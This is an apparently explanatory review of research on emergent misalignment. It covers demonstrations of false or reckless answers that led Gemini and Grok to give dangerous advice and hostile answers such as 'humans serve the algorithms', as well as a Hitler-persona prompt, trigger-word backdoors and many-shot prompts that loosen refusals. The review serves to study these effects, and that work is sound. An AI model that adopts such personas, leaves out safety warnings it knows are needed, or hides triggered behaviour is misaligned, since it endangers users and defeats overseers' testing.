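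A larger uncertainty is what the false-belief figure measures, since Liu and colleagues did not repeat that comparison on the 35 unrelated questions. A model that has learned to give false answers will also give them about medicine and safety, and a judge will score many of these as harmful. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Gemini 3 Pro. Continuing a pattern of incorrect answers, the model told an untrained swimmer who planned to scuba dive in the ocean that nothing bad would happen, which is dangerous advice but also another false answer.

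Other replies are harder to explain as a habit of giving false answers. After one false answer about positive numbers and another about tinfoil hats, Gemini 3 Pro responded to a question about human control of AI by stating that "humans serve the algorithms". A single misalignment rate counts this reply the same as the diving advice. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark that scores eight behaviors separately, including hallucination, deception and hostility to humans, and found that fine-tuned models with similar overall rates can score very differently on the individual behaviors. A benchmark like this could show how much of the 16 percent on the false-belief prompts is only more false answers.

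Afonin and colleagues found a similar effect earlier, using 16 misconceptions, 48 questions and GPT-4o as the judge. They removed misconceptions that could hurt someone directly, such as false beliefs about heart attacks. The misalignment rate was 24.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 15.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7 for Grok 4 and zero for one of the Qwen models. The gap between 24.2 and 16.3 percent is hard to interpret because the two studies used different models, questions and judges. Both studies found that false answers can have this effect in Google's models.

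### Harmful content and an invitation to continue it

To find out which of the differences between demonstrations and documents matters, Liu and colleagues presented the same financial advice in eight ways, with 128 answers for each. Ordinary demonstrations led to misaligned answers 37.5 percent of the time. Documents led to none, with or without a header identifying them as context. Question-and-answer pairs had almost no effect when labeled as negative examples (0 percent) or other people's cases (0.8 percent), so the question-and-answer layout isn't the cause. A log of an assistant's earlier responses led to misaligned answers 3.9 percent of the time. When the prompt also asked the model to continue in the same manner, the rate rose to 52.3 percent for the log and 68.0 percent for the documents.

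A request to imitate a text might also make a model reckless, whatever the text contains. To test this, the researchers tried both harmful and safe documents under neutral framing and with a request to continue. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers for each combination.

| Content | Harmful, neutral | Harmful, continue | Safe, neutral | Safe, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 0.0 | 54.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
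| Extreme sports | 1.4 | 54.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| False beliefs | 0.8 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Harmful content had almost no effect without an invitation to continue it, and an invitation to continue safe content had no effect. The finance and sports rows use the 35 unrelated questions, with safe texts of nearly the same length as the harmful ones. The false-belief row uses all 64 questions, and its safe texts were not matched for length. Examples are not essential, since a description of a misaligned persona without any examples produced rates of 68.8 percent for finance, 42.2 percent for sports and 32.8 percent for false beliefs.

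The near-zero rates for documents may mean that Gemini rejected the advice in them, so they don't show that models can safely read false or harmful text. They also provide little evidence about what would happen if the model believed a false document. A lesson can spread only if the model has adopted it, and Gemini seems not to have adopted the advice even on the documents' own subject. In a separate experiment, a search system retrieved a mixture of harmful and safe documents for questions about finance and sports. Under neutral framing, only 1.0 percent of the finance answers and 2.6 percent of the sports answers were unsafe. A request to follow the documents raised these figures to 18.8 and 54.5 percent.

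Retrieved finance documents with the request to follow also led to 7 misaligned answers out of 256 on the full set of 64 questions, compared with none under neutral framing. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Gemini and Grok treat tool output differently

Assistants increasingly read text from tools such as search functions or databases. Liu and colleagues placed the same bad advice either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a tool it had called. They then asked the 35 new questions, with or without a request to continue the pattern, and collected 105 answers per condition.

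Without the request, the misalignment rate was between 0 and 4.8 percent in every condition. With it, when the advice was in the model's own earlier turns, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 52.4 percent for finance and 45.7 percent for sports, and Grok 4.1's was 35.2 and 19.0 percent. When the advice came from a tool, Gemini's rates were 44.8 and 45.7 percent, but Grok's were only 1.0 and 1.9 percent. In one case Grok declined to continue the tool's pattern and gave an ordinary answer about rehabilitation and fair courts.

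The difference within Grok is large, but the evidence for it is inconclusive. The questions fall into seven groups by the trait they probe, and a test that accounts for this grouping gave corrected p-values of 0.094 for finance and 0.063 for sports. If the difference is real, some models treat their own apparent earlier replies differently from tool results, and this protects them even against an explicit request. An application that pastes tool results into the conversation as plain text would remove that protection.

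The low rates without a request also mean that the risk in ordinary chats is limited. In Camassa and Shiller's tests, models started following a pattern of earlier replies sooner when the replies were fixed phrases than when they were varied sentences. Here the model had to write varied advice, and its own earlier bad advice was not enough to make it keep giving bad advice. The high rates without an explicit request came from a different layout, in which one message lists all the examples and leaves the last response for the model to complete.

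### Models that did not show the effect

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers after either demonstrations or documents, for both finance and false beliefs. These models were tested on only 16 questions, with 32 answers per condition, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent. In the full test, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9 percent of the time after financial demonstrations and 12.5 percent after false beliefs. A model with a rate of 10.9 percent would give no misaligned answers in 32 only about once in 40 tries, so an effect as large as Grok's is unlikely in the three models. Kimi K2.5 had a rate of 6.2 percent after false beliefs, and the small test would miss an effect of that size about one time in eight. Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the answers in the study, which makes its own result slightly less certain.

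The open models were also mostly unaffected. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B and two Mistral models, some of them with up to 128 examples. Most rates were zero, and the models often refused or became incoherent instead of continuing the reckless pattern. Qwen3-32B had the highest rate, 9.6 percent after 128 sports demonstrations, but it also reached 7.7 percent after sports documents, so the framing made little difference.

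Gemini's susceptibility also depended on the number of examples. The table shows its misalignment rate for each number of examples, as a percentage of the answers that passed the filter.

| Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

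The finance effect faded as the number of examples grew and refusals became more common. The false-belief effect rose between two and four examples, then stayed fairly level before dipping somewhat at the end. Afonin and colleagues found that misalignment in Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking increased from 2 to 32 false answers. In both studies, misalignment rose with the first few false answers, but the results differ on the effect of adding more. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so they could not tell whether the decline came from the number of examples, their content or the length of the prompt.

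The decline in finance, like the dip in GPT-4's errors on false sums, does not fit a Bayesian formula with only two hypotheses. A third hypothesis, that the prompt is an attack or a test, might explain it. A long series of reckless answers could make this hypothesis more likely, and a model trained to recognize attacks and tests would then refuse. This is a guess, but it would explain why the harmful advice faded so much more than the harmless misconceptions.

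In Afonin and colleagues' tests, larger models and models with reasoning turned on were not generally less misaligned. Across nine comparisons within model families, the larger model's misalignment rate was clearly higher in five, clearly lower in one, and similar in three. With reasoning turned on, the rate rose from 12.8 to 15.9 percent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.8 to 4.5 percent in Grok 4.1 Fast, though these differences could be due to chance.

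Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since these experiments. Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the experiments on those models, so it is unknown whether Google's current models are still susceptible.

### How reliable is the judge?

The misalignment rate depends on how one model, the judge, scores another model's answers, and small choices can change it considerably. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers in different ways, and the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent depending on the judge and on whether an answer exactly at a threshold counted. The paper also criticizes the usual instructions to the judge, which mention that the model might be harmful and so may bias the judge toward harsh scores.

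Correlations between model judges and human scores vary too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues compared a model judge with human scores on 200 answers from fine-tuned models and found a rank correlation of only 0.60. Their judge had to rate how evil each answer was from 0 to 100, which is harder than deciding whether an answer falls below a threshold.

Liu and colleagues had two people label 320 of Gemini's answers from the finance and sports experiments without knowing which prompts had produced them, and a third person settled the six disagreements. The human labels gave misalignment rates of 31.3 percent after finance demonstrations and 26.3 percent after sports demonstrations, while the judge's scores gave 27.5 and 26.3 percent. After documents, the human rates were 0 and 1.3 percent, and the judge found no misaligned answers. The judge flagged 85 percent of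 the answers that people considered misaligned, and people agreed with 93 percent of its flags. The researchers checked the false-belief results with a second model, GPT-5.5, which gave rates of 17.2 percent for demonstrations and 2.0 percent for documents.

The judge did much worse on answers from the later experiments. A human rater labeled 80 of these answers, chosen to include difficult cases. The rater agreed with all 14 of the judge's flags and found 20 more misaligned answers that the judge had missed. When Gemini had been asked to continue the bad advice in its own turns or in tool output, the rater considered all 11 sampled answers misaligned, but the judge had flagged only two. The rater found no misaligned answers among those sampled from neutral prompts.

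GPT-4o, the judge in the earlier study, made the same kind of error. Two of the study's authors labeled 136 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o missed 9 of the 26 that one considered misaligned and 11 of the 27 that the other did. It wrongly flagged at most one answer. The true rates in the affected conditions are therefore probably higher than the published ones in both studies. The choice of judge could explain a difference between 1 and 4 percent, but not one as large as that between 0.6 and 30.6 percent.

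### Could this be ordinary instruction following?

Ordinary instruction following could explain all these figures. If a prompt asks a model to keep the attitude and decision rule of a reckless text, an obedient model will give reckless answers, and if the text is safe, it will give safe ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following predicts the pattern in their factorial experiment.

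The objection is strongest for the conditions with an explicit request. The plain demonstrations have none, but an empty response after eight similar ones is still a strong hint about what should come next. Afonin and colleagues tested this reading by instructing models to prioritize either the context or safety. In Gemini 3 Pro, misalignment after false answers rose from 24.2 to 41.2 percent with instructions to prioritize the context and fell to 1.2 percent with instructions to prioritize safety. In Grok 4, prioritizing the context made almost no difference (7.7 and 7.3 percent). Liu and colleagues also found that a system message labeling the text as untrusted evidence removed the effect in Gemini.

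The reasoning that models write before answering also fits a conflict between following the prompt and giving safe advice better than it fits a general loss of trust in training. Afonin and colleagues found words such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless" in 67 percent of 264 reasoning traces from misaligned answers. In the diving case, Gemini 3 Pro weighed completing the pattern of incorrect answers against giving safe advice, wrote that safety warnings would break the pattern, and left them out. Its reasoning still identified the answer as unsafe.

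The experiments show that exposure to harmful text is not enough to produce the effect, and that neither the question-and-answer format nor the request to continue produces it without bad content. They do not show whether a model continues the text because it treats the pattern as an instruction or because it infers what sort of speaker would answer this way. Liu and colleagues looked for an internal cause in the open model gpt-oss-20B and found a direction that separated harmful text with a request to continue from the other combinations. But steering the model along this direction changed its answers no more reliably than steering along unrelated directions.

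The explanation matters for altered rules, though not for a person who asks about diving and gets a reckless answer. If models are only following an implied instruction, eight reviews with swapped labels amount to an instruction to swap labels, and there is nothing reckless in that to carry over to another question. To separate the explanations, one could end the exercise openly, for example by thanking the model and changing the subject, and then ask the unrelated question. An implied instruction should lapse at that point, while a lasting change in how the model weighs its training should not.

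### Misconceptions are not a reversed rule

The misconceptions in these prompts do not follow a consistent rule. A model can't work out the next false answer from the claim that bulls hate red or that people use only a small part of their brains. In this respect, the misconceptions resemble GPT-4's random false sums more than flipped labels. Many also come from recognizable kinds of speakers, such as people who believe in curses or conspiracies.

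Another comparison, by Afonin and colleagues, comes closer to altered rules. They compared conspiracy theories with false answers to logical questions, such as a denial that all positive numbers are positive. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model | Logical falsehoods | Conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.1 | 32.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.0 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.0 | 2.5 |
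| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 4.0 | 7.7 |

In Gemini and Grok, denying a logical truth had much less effect than a conspiracy theory. Under the general-discount hypothesis, in which any false answer weakens a model's trust in its training, it should have had at least as much effect, because the model has every reason to be certain of a logical truth. The comparison was preliminary, and rates of 3 or 4 percent are small enough for the choice of judge to matter. Even so, the result counts against the hypothesis and suggests that the kind of falsehood matters more than the fact that the answers are false.

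True answers in the same prompt also reduce the effect sharply. In Gemini 3 Pro, the misalignment rate fell from 24.2 percent when all 16 answers were false to 7.9 percent when a quarter were true and 1.6 percent when half were. The true answers lower the rate beyond just reducing the number of false ones, since Liu and colleagues got 16.1 percent from Gemini 3.1 Pro with only four false answers and no true ones. A Bayesian learner would behave similarly, because each true answer is evidence against the idea that everything in the prompt is false. Real prompts that alter one rule usually also contain plenty of ordinary text, which should limit any spread.

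The format of flipped labels is another reason to expect less spread from them. Afonin and colleagues tested four models with examples of insecure code, and none gave misaligned answers, which they suggest is because code is too different from open questions. Li and colleagues found that, in fine-tuned models, moving the same content between code and advice format cut misalignment by about half on average. One-word labels differ from a paragraph of advice at least as much as code does.

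None of these experiments tested whether models refuse harmful requests, because the questions were harmless. If a model refuses one anyway, its answer does not count as misaligned. Refusals can therefore lower the misalignment rate, so Domingues and colleagues record them separately. Refusals probably did lower the rate when Gemini saw more financial examples. A model could give a diver reckless advice after reading a page of misconceptions and still decline to help build a weapon. Checking this would require a test with harmful requests.

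## When examples suggest a character instead of a rule

The misconceptions and reckless advice in Liu's and Afonin's prompts were themselves bad answers, so a model could become misaligned just by producing more like them. Berczi, Kim and colleagues removed this possibility in a February 2026 blog post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization*. Their prompts contained only true, harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, none of which identified him on its own. The model's answers on other subjects still became much worse.

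### Harmless facts about Hitler

Each demonstration paired a question about something like favorite music, daily habits or birthplace with a first-person answer. In one answer, the speaker was born in Austria near the German border, which is true of many people. The researchers varied how many of these facts they put in Llama 3.3 70B's prompt, then asked a new question. To measure identity, they asked for the speaker's name, birth year, town of birth and parents' names. To measure alignment, they asked five questions unrelated to the biography, such as what the model would wish for or do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times, and GPT-4o-mini scored the alignment answers from 0 to 100.

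With about six facts in the prompt, half of the identity answers matched Hitler, and with 15 nearly all did. This rise followed the log-odds curve that Bigelow and colleagues had fitted to other personas. Alignment fell as the model adopted the new identity.

| Questions | Alignment without facts | Alignment with facts |
|---|---|---|
| The five main questions | about 92 | about 53 |
| A broader set of 38 | about 91 | about 74 |
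| Misalignment questions within the 38 | about 91 | about 68 |

The size of the fall on the five main questions is uncertain. Berczi and colleagues also put Llama's alignment at only 20 to 30 percent with 32 facts, without explaining how this relates to the average score of 53. That average could mean that half the answers stayed at 92 while the other half fell to 14, or that all of them dropped to 53. Only the first case would give a high broad misalignment rate.

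The identity answers prove little on their own, since a model can complete a biography without changing in any other way. The alignment answers are more informative because the facts contain no political or ethical statements to copy. The model must have worked out whose biography it was reading and used what it knew about that person's views. Still, a question about ruling the world invites those views more than most questions do. This probably explains the smaller fall on the broader set, which also covers daily life, science and ethics, and AI and society. Answers to the questions on AI and society hardly changed under the Hitler persona.

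Other models followed the same pattern to different degrees. GPT-4.1 took on the identity in about 90 percent of answers, but its alignment fell only to between 70 and 80. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B resisted most. The three open models come from different developers, so this order is weak evidence about the effect of size. Resistance also varied with the character. With facts about the Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44 percent of the time after a single fact, while Llama reached only about 30 percent after 32 facts.

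### Why bird names had no effect

The same method failed with old German city names, Israeli dishes and old bird names, where even 90 examples produced essentially no change in persona. Berczi and colleagues had taken these datasets from earlier work on fine-tuning, where they did have an effect. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned archaic bird names in training and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

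Berczi and colleagues' explanation is that a prompt can only lead a model to a character it has already learned well in pretraining. Their results for American presidents are consistent with this, since facts about Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt led to president-related answers 40 to 60 percent of the time. A list of old bird names, by contrast, is not associated with any famous individual, and could come from a Victorian naturalist or a modern birdwatcher with an old book.

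A related explanation is Bayesian. If each biographical fact is ten times more likely to come from Hitler than from an ordinary assistant, six facts multiply the odds in favor of Hitler by a million, which can overcome a very low prior. No narrow rule explains the facts equally well, because a birthplace and a taste in music have nothing in common except the person. Old bird names, in contrast, all fit the rule "use the old name for birds", which does not imply different answers to other questions.

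Like the bird names, flipped labels point to no well-known character and can all be explained by one short rule. A longer list of labels would not show whether they came from a malicious clerk or an honest one told to swap them. The task also leaves little room for character to show. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a 2026 study of fine-tuned models, found that misalignment spread most when the test task matched the training task. It gives the example of summarizing a math passage, which a model can hardly do in a misaligned way without becoming incoherent. A one-word label leaves even less room for misalignment than a summary does.

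However, this argument is by analogy, because the study did not include flipped labels. A model may also recognize a type of speaker rather than an individual. Someone who calls every delightful meal "negative" could be sarcastic, and sarcasm matters in models trained on wrong answers.

### Tags that keep two behaviors apart

Berczi and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn two characters from one prompt and keep them separate. They mixed Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary replies, in which the assistant explained, for example, that an AI has no birthplace. They put start and end markers around only the Hitler facts. When the new question had the same markers, the model identified as Hitler almost every time. Without them, it stayed closer to the normal assistant.

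When the researchers moved the markers to the ordinary replies, the unmarked questions elicited the Hitler persona instead. The markers have no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned from the prompt which behavior belonged to which format. A story's setting can have the same effect. The Terminator is a killer in the 1984 film but a protector in the sequel, which is set in 1995. When the prompt gave the year as 1995, Llama and GPT-4.1 gave evil answers only about 2 to 8 percent of the time.

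These results show that a model can apply what it learns from a prompt to only part of a conversation. A model that can adopt a Hitler persona only on marked questions should also be able to swap labels only on restaurant reviews. But the prompt in the tag experiment made the boundary explicit, with equal numbers of examples of the normal and new behavior. A prompt with only swapped labels contains no normal answers, so the model has to infer the boundary from the change of subject alone.

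The same ability can also hide a problem, because a tester who never uses the marker would see only the normal assistant. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, produced this kind of hidden behavior by fine-tuning models on 500 malicious answers to prompts with a trigger word and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. In tests on health questions, the malicious trait rose sharply with the trigger and stayed near its usual level without it. However, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) notes that trained behavior can also leak broadly into unintended contexts.

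### Training on wrong answers

Fine-tuning provides much more evidence on whether false answers lead to bad character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each subject, along with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong set of answers. The researchers then gave each trained model 44 prompts and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

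Training on wrong answers caused misalignment to a similar degree in every subject, including math, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, partly because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the researchers did not count. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the normal version, so the effect in these experiments does not depend on wrong answers undoing safety training.

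To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activations into features. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then steered the model with each. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

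Several of the other features concern sarcasm, and two are directly relevant to altered rules. One responds to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. Another responds to sarcastic advice. In two of the three chat excerpts illustrating it, an assistant deliberately gives the opposite of good advice, once as part of a game. A prompt that reverses answers might therefore activate features that can make a model misaligned. But the excerpts contain bad advice, and nobody appears to have checked whether a page of swapped labels activates the same features.

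Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. At least in GPT-4o, then, the tendencies to say false things and to recommend crimes are partly separate, so a prompt could encourage a model to say false things without encouraging it to recommend crimes.

The origin of the errors may matter as well. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 5,039 low-quality math answers written by people, misalignment stayed below 1 percent once they excluded models that had become too incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. The character account can explain this, since people who get a sum wrong are usually trying to get it right, whereas someone who writes wrong answers on purpose is joking or doing harm. But the models became incoherent after only five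 to ten training steps, so they may have had too little training for misalignment to appear. The researchers do not rule out that human errors could cause it.

### Follow-ups from 2026

Later studies mostly support the idea that training strengthens characters a model already contains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent by steering with a single feature. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any harmful training, so they cannot be a by-product of that training.

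Su and colleagues make a stronger claim, that character matters much more than error. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B either on incorrect advice or on answers from a model instructed to be evil. The evil answers made both models strongly misaligned and left their scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged. Incorrect advice lowered the knowledge scores but caused almost no misalignment. The comparison is not entirely fair, because answers written to be evil already display the malice that the judge scores. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also conflicts with what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, though the smaller models and different judge may explain part of the gap. Still, the result shows that training on false answers does not always lead to malice.

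The amount of spread may still be predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trait inside and outside the subject of their training. After a standard statistical transformation, the two rates fell roughly on the same line for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Training for less time moved a model down this line, so the trait spread less mainly because the model had learned it less well. Training only the later layers gave a flatter line for unsafe behavior. These models learned the behavior strongly in the original subject but were less misaligned elsewhere. It is unknown whether prompting produces a similar line, but an experiment could test this by increasing the number of flipped labels in the prompt.

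### Why prompts may differ from fine-tuning

Prompts and fine-tuning may well act alike. Berczi and colleagues propose that both add to the same log-odds: training shifts the starting point, and the prompt supplies further evidence. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and others in which the same internal directions for traits such as "evil" responded to training data, instructions and examples in the prompt.

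The old bird names are a clear exception, since training on them changed a model but prompting with them did not. Bad medical advice may be another. The table compares misalignment rates, in percent, from two sources. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested fine-tuned models, while Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro after a single set of eight demonstrations per subject.

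| Subject of the bad advice | Fine-tuned models | Gemini with eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8 | 4.7 |
| Finance | 34.5 | 40.0 |
| Sports | 27.3 | 27.0 |

The models and questions differ, so the similar figures for finance and sports may be a coincidence. Still, from the fine-tuning results alone, one would have expected medical advice to be about as harmful in a prompt as sports advice.

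The two methods can also differ in how deeply they change a model. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used Berczi's method with 15 historical characters, ten of them real people. They wrote false statements that each character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an ether, and used a probe to measure how true Llama 3.3 70B internally represented them to be. Instructions and biographical facts changed what the model said but barely changed the probe's readings. Fine-tuning the model to play a character moved such statements only 0.05 of the way from false to true. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice moved false claims about historical atrocities 0.28 of the way, although only 6 percent of that model's answers to the usual open questions were misaligned.

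The model trained on bad advice also defended its false claims more often when the researchers challenged them, 56 percent of the time compared with 14 percent for the model trained to play a character. These results fit Lampinen and colleagues' finding that explicit fiction changed a model's representations much less than claims presented as the model's own. They suggest that a model adopting a character from a prompt is closer to playing a role than to changing its beliefs.

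Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this damage from a shift toward a harmful character. A prompt does not change the weights, so any such damage it causes should end with the conversation.

### A character or a continued pattern?

The Hitler experiment shows that the model does more than repeat words or apply a fixed rule for turning questions into answers, because nothing in a list of musical tastes determines what to say about gender roles. A skeptic could still say that the model only continues a pattern, in the sense of continuing a document as its author would, but this accepts most of the character account. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives both the same mathematical form, in which a persona is a hidden task and the statements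 in the prompt are samples from it. The remaining dispute is over how much the model infers about the speaker beyond what it needs to predict the next example.

A control by Sturgeon and colleagues suggests that the facts have to fit one person. They replaced a character's first-person facts with a mixture from several other characters, or with neutral facts of the same length, and neither version reproduced the small internal shift toward the character's beliefs. In initial results from Berczi and colleagues, however, the model sometimes answers in character while aware that it is imitating someone, and sometimes describes the character in the third person, which looks more like completing an exercise than taking on the character.

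The character account also has gaps that its proponents acknowledge. Marks and colleagues discuss strings of near-nonsense that make models comply with harmful requests, even though reading them would not make any recognizable character more helpful. They attribute this to flaws in how the model portrays its character. If they are right, a loss of refusals after flipped labels would not by itself show that the model had inferred a malicious speaker.

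For flipped labels, the rule explanation is currently stronger, because Gao and Gao's lookup circuit can produce the swapped answers without representing who wrote them. An experiment could give two groups of models the same swapped labels, telling one group that a careless trainee wrote them and the other that a saboteur did. If only the rule matters, the two groups should behave the same on unrelated questions. A difference would support the character account, provided that it disappeared when the same descriptions came with correct labels.

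## Whether reversed rules loosen refusals

No published experiment appears to have changed only harmless rules in a prompt, such as the labels of reviews or the results of sums, and then counted how many harmful requests the model declines. Researchers would need such an experiment to find out whether altered rules weaken refusals, because a model's bad answers to harmless questions do not show how it will respond to a dangerous request.

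Several studies come close to testing whether reversed rules loosen refusals. In *When Context Misleads*, Li and colleagues taught six leading models false scientific rules through demonstrations. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the false rule in 40 percent of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 82 percent, so current models often adopt such rules, but every test question was about the altered rule. Two studies, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Afonin and colleagues, tested unrelated questions, all of them harmless. Two others used harmful requests, but one taught the model false facts through training instead of demonstrations, and the other used demonstrations that broke no familiar rule.

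### Training on harmless falsehoods

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about math, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In math, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 percent after training on the most absurd ones. Wang and colleagues had found a slight difference in the opposite direction in GPT-4o, partly because they did not count absurd replies.

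In a more realistic test, the researchers changed a single fact per model. One model learned that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union, and another that the German parliament had rejected the law legalizing cannabis. Control models learned the true version from answers to the same questions. Each model then received 313 harmful requests, and a judge scored how much harmful help it gave, with a maximum score of 1. The model with the false Brexit result scored 0.042 and its control 0.020. The order was reversed for the cannabis law, where the model with the false version scored 0.018 and its control 0.038.

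The two differences are about the same size and in opposite directions, so they look more like chance than an effect. All four scores are close to zero, and each comes from a single training run. Still, training on a false fact made this model misaligned on other questions without a consistent rise in harmful help, so a high rate of broad misalignment does not imply a low refusal rate.

The smaller and older Qwen2.5-7B lost its refusals even after training on the mildest errors. The errors may not be the cause, since Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data can also weaken refusals.

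### Does harmless help make harmful help more likely?

Dai and Patel kept the weights fixed and changed only the prompt. They filled a chat with earlier exchanges in which the assistant had helped, sometimes with harmless requests and sometimes with harmful ones, and ended it with a new harmful request. The 1,404 test requests came from three public benchmarks. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B, all of them open and tuned to follow instructions. They compared three hypotheses about which demonstrations matter:

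- Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns that the assistant always helps. Harmless and harmful demonstrations then have the same effect, and only their total number matters.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, help with a harmless request tells the model nothing new, because it would have helped anyway. Only the number of harmful demonstrations matters.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter but not equally. Harmless demonstrations can make harmful help more likely, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or less likely, which they call dilution.

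One experiment tested the total-count hypothesis by fixing the number of demonstrations at values from 4 to 128 and varying the harmful share from none to all. If only the total mattered, compliance would stay level. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma it generally rose with the harmful share, which rules the hypothesis out for these models. The result was similar whether the harmless exchanges were general chat, requests that only sound dangerous, or harmful requests rewritten to be harmless. Whether the assistant had helped with something harmful evidently mattered more than the topic or the wording.

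The evidence from GPT-OSS is weaker because neither kind of demonstration changed its behavior much. The differences were statistically significant at four of the six totals when the harmless material was general chat, and at none when it was the rewritten requests.

Next, Dai and Patel put 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations in the prompt and varied the number of harmless ones. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of compliance from the number of harmful demonstrations H and harmless demonstrations B:

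```
log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)
```

The remaining hypotheses predict different values for the coefficient β₂. It should be near zero if only harmful demonstrations matter, positive for amplification and negative for dilution. The last column of the table shows what each coefficient implies for 31 harmless demonstrations.

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Effect of 31 harmless demonstrations on the odds |
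|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |

For Gemma, log(31 + 1) is about 3.47, and multiplying it by −0.201 gives −0.70. Since e^−0.70 is about 0.50, 31 harmless demonstrations halve the odds of compliance. If Gemma would otherwise comply with 60 percent of the requests, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and the rate falls to about 43 percent. The effect in GPT-OSS is tiny and in the opposite direction. It would raise a compliance rate of 10.3 percent to about 11.4 percent.

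Dai and Patel suggest that harmless exchanges reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant in Llama and Gemma. In Llama, compliance was 10.5 percentage points lower with 48 harmless and 16 harmful demonstrations than with no demonstrations. This favors the character explanation over the simpler one that harmless exchanges only make the harmful demonstrations a smaller part of the prompt, which should not push compliance below its level with no demonstrations. However, the greater length of the prompt may have contributed to the drop.

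### The same model at three stages of training

The OLMo developers publish intermediate versions of their models, so Dai and Patel could repeat the regression after each stage of post-training. After supervised instruction tuning alone, β₂ was +0.092. By that estimate, 31 harmless demonstrations raise the odds of harmful help by about 38 percent. The coefficient was −0.011 after preference optimization and −0.012 after the final reinforcement learning. Neither was distinguishable from zero.

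Too little data is unlikely to explain why the result for the middle version is not significant. The regression used about 42,000 answers, and the published p-value of 0.13 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.026 to +0.003, well below the earlier effect of +0.092.

Dai and Patel take this as a sign that refusals are at first entangled with the model's general readiness to cooperate, and that the two separate during preference optimization. They leave open whether the model's internal representations changed. The comparison also cannot show which part of preference optimization was responsible. Unlike instruction tuning, this stage contrasts a better answer with a worse one, but in the published recipe for Olmo 3 it also had twice the share of safety prompts. Either difference could explain the change, and no other model family in the study had intermediate versions to compare.

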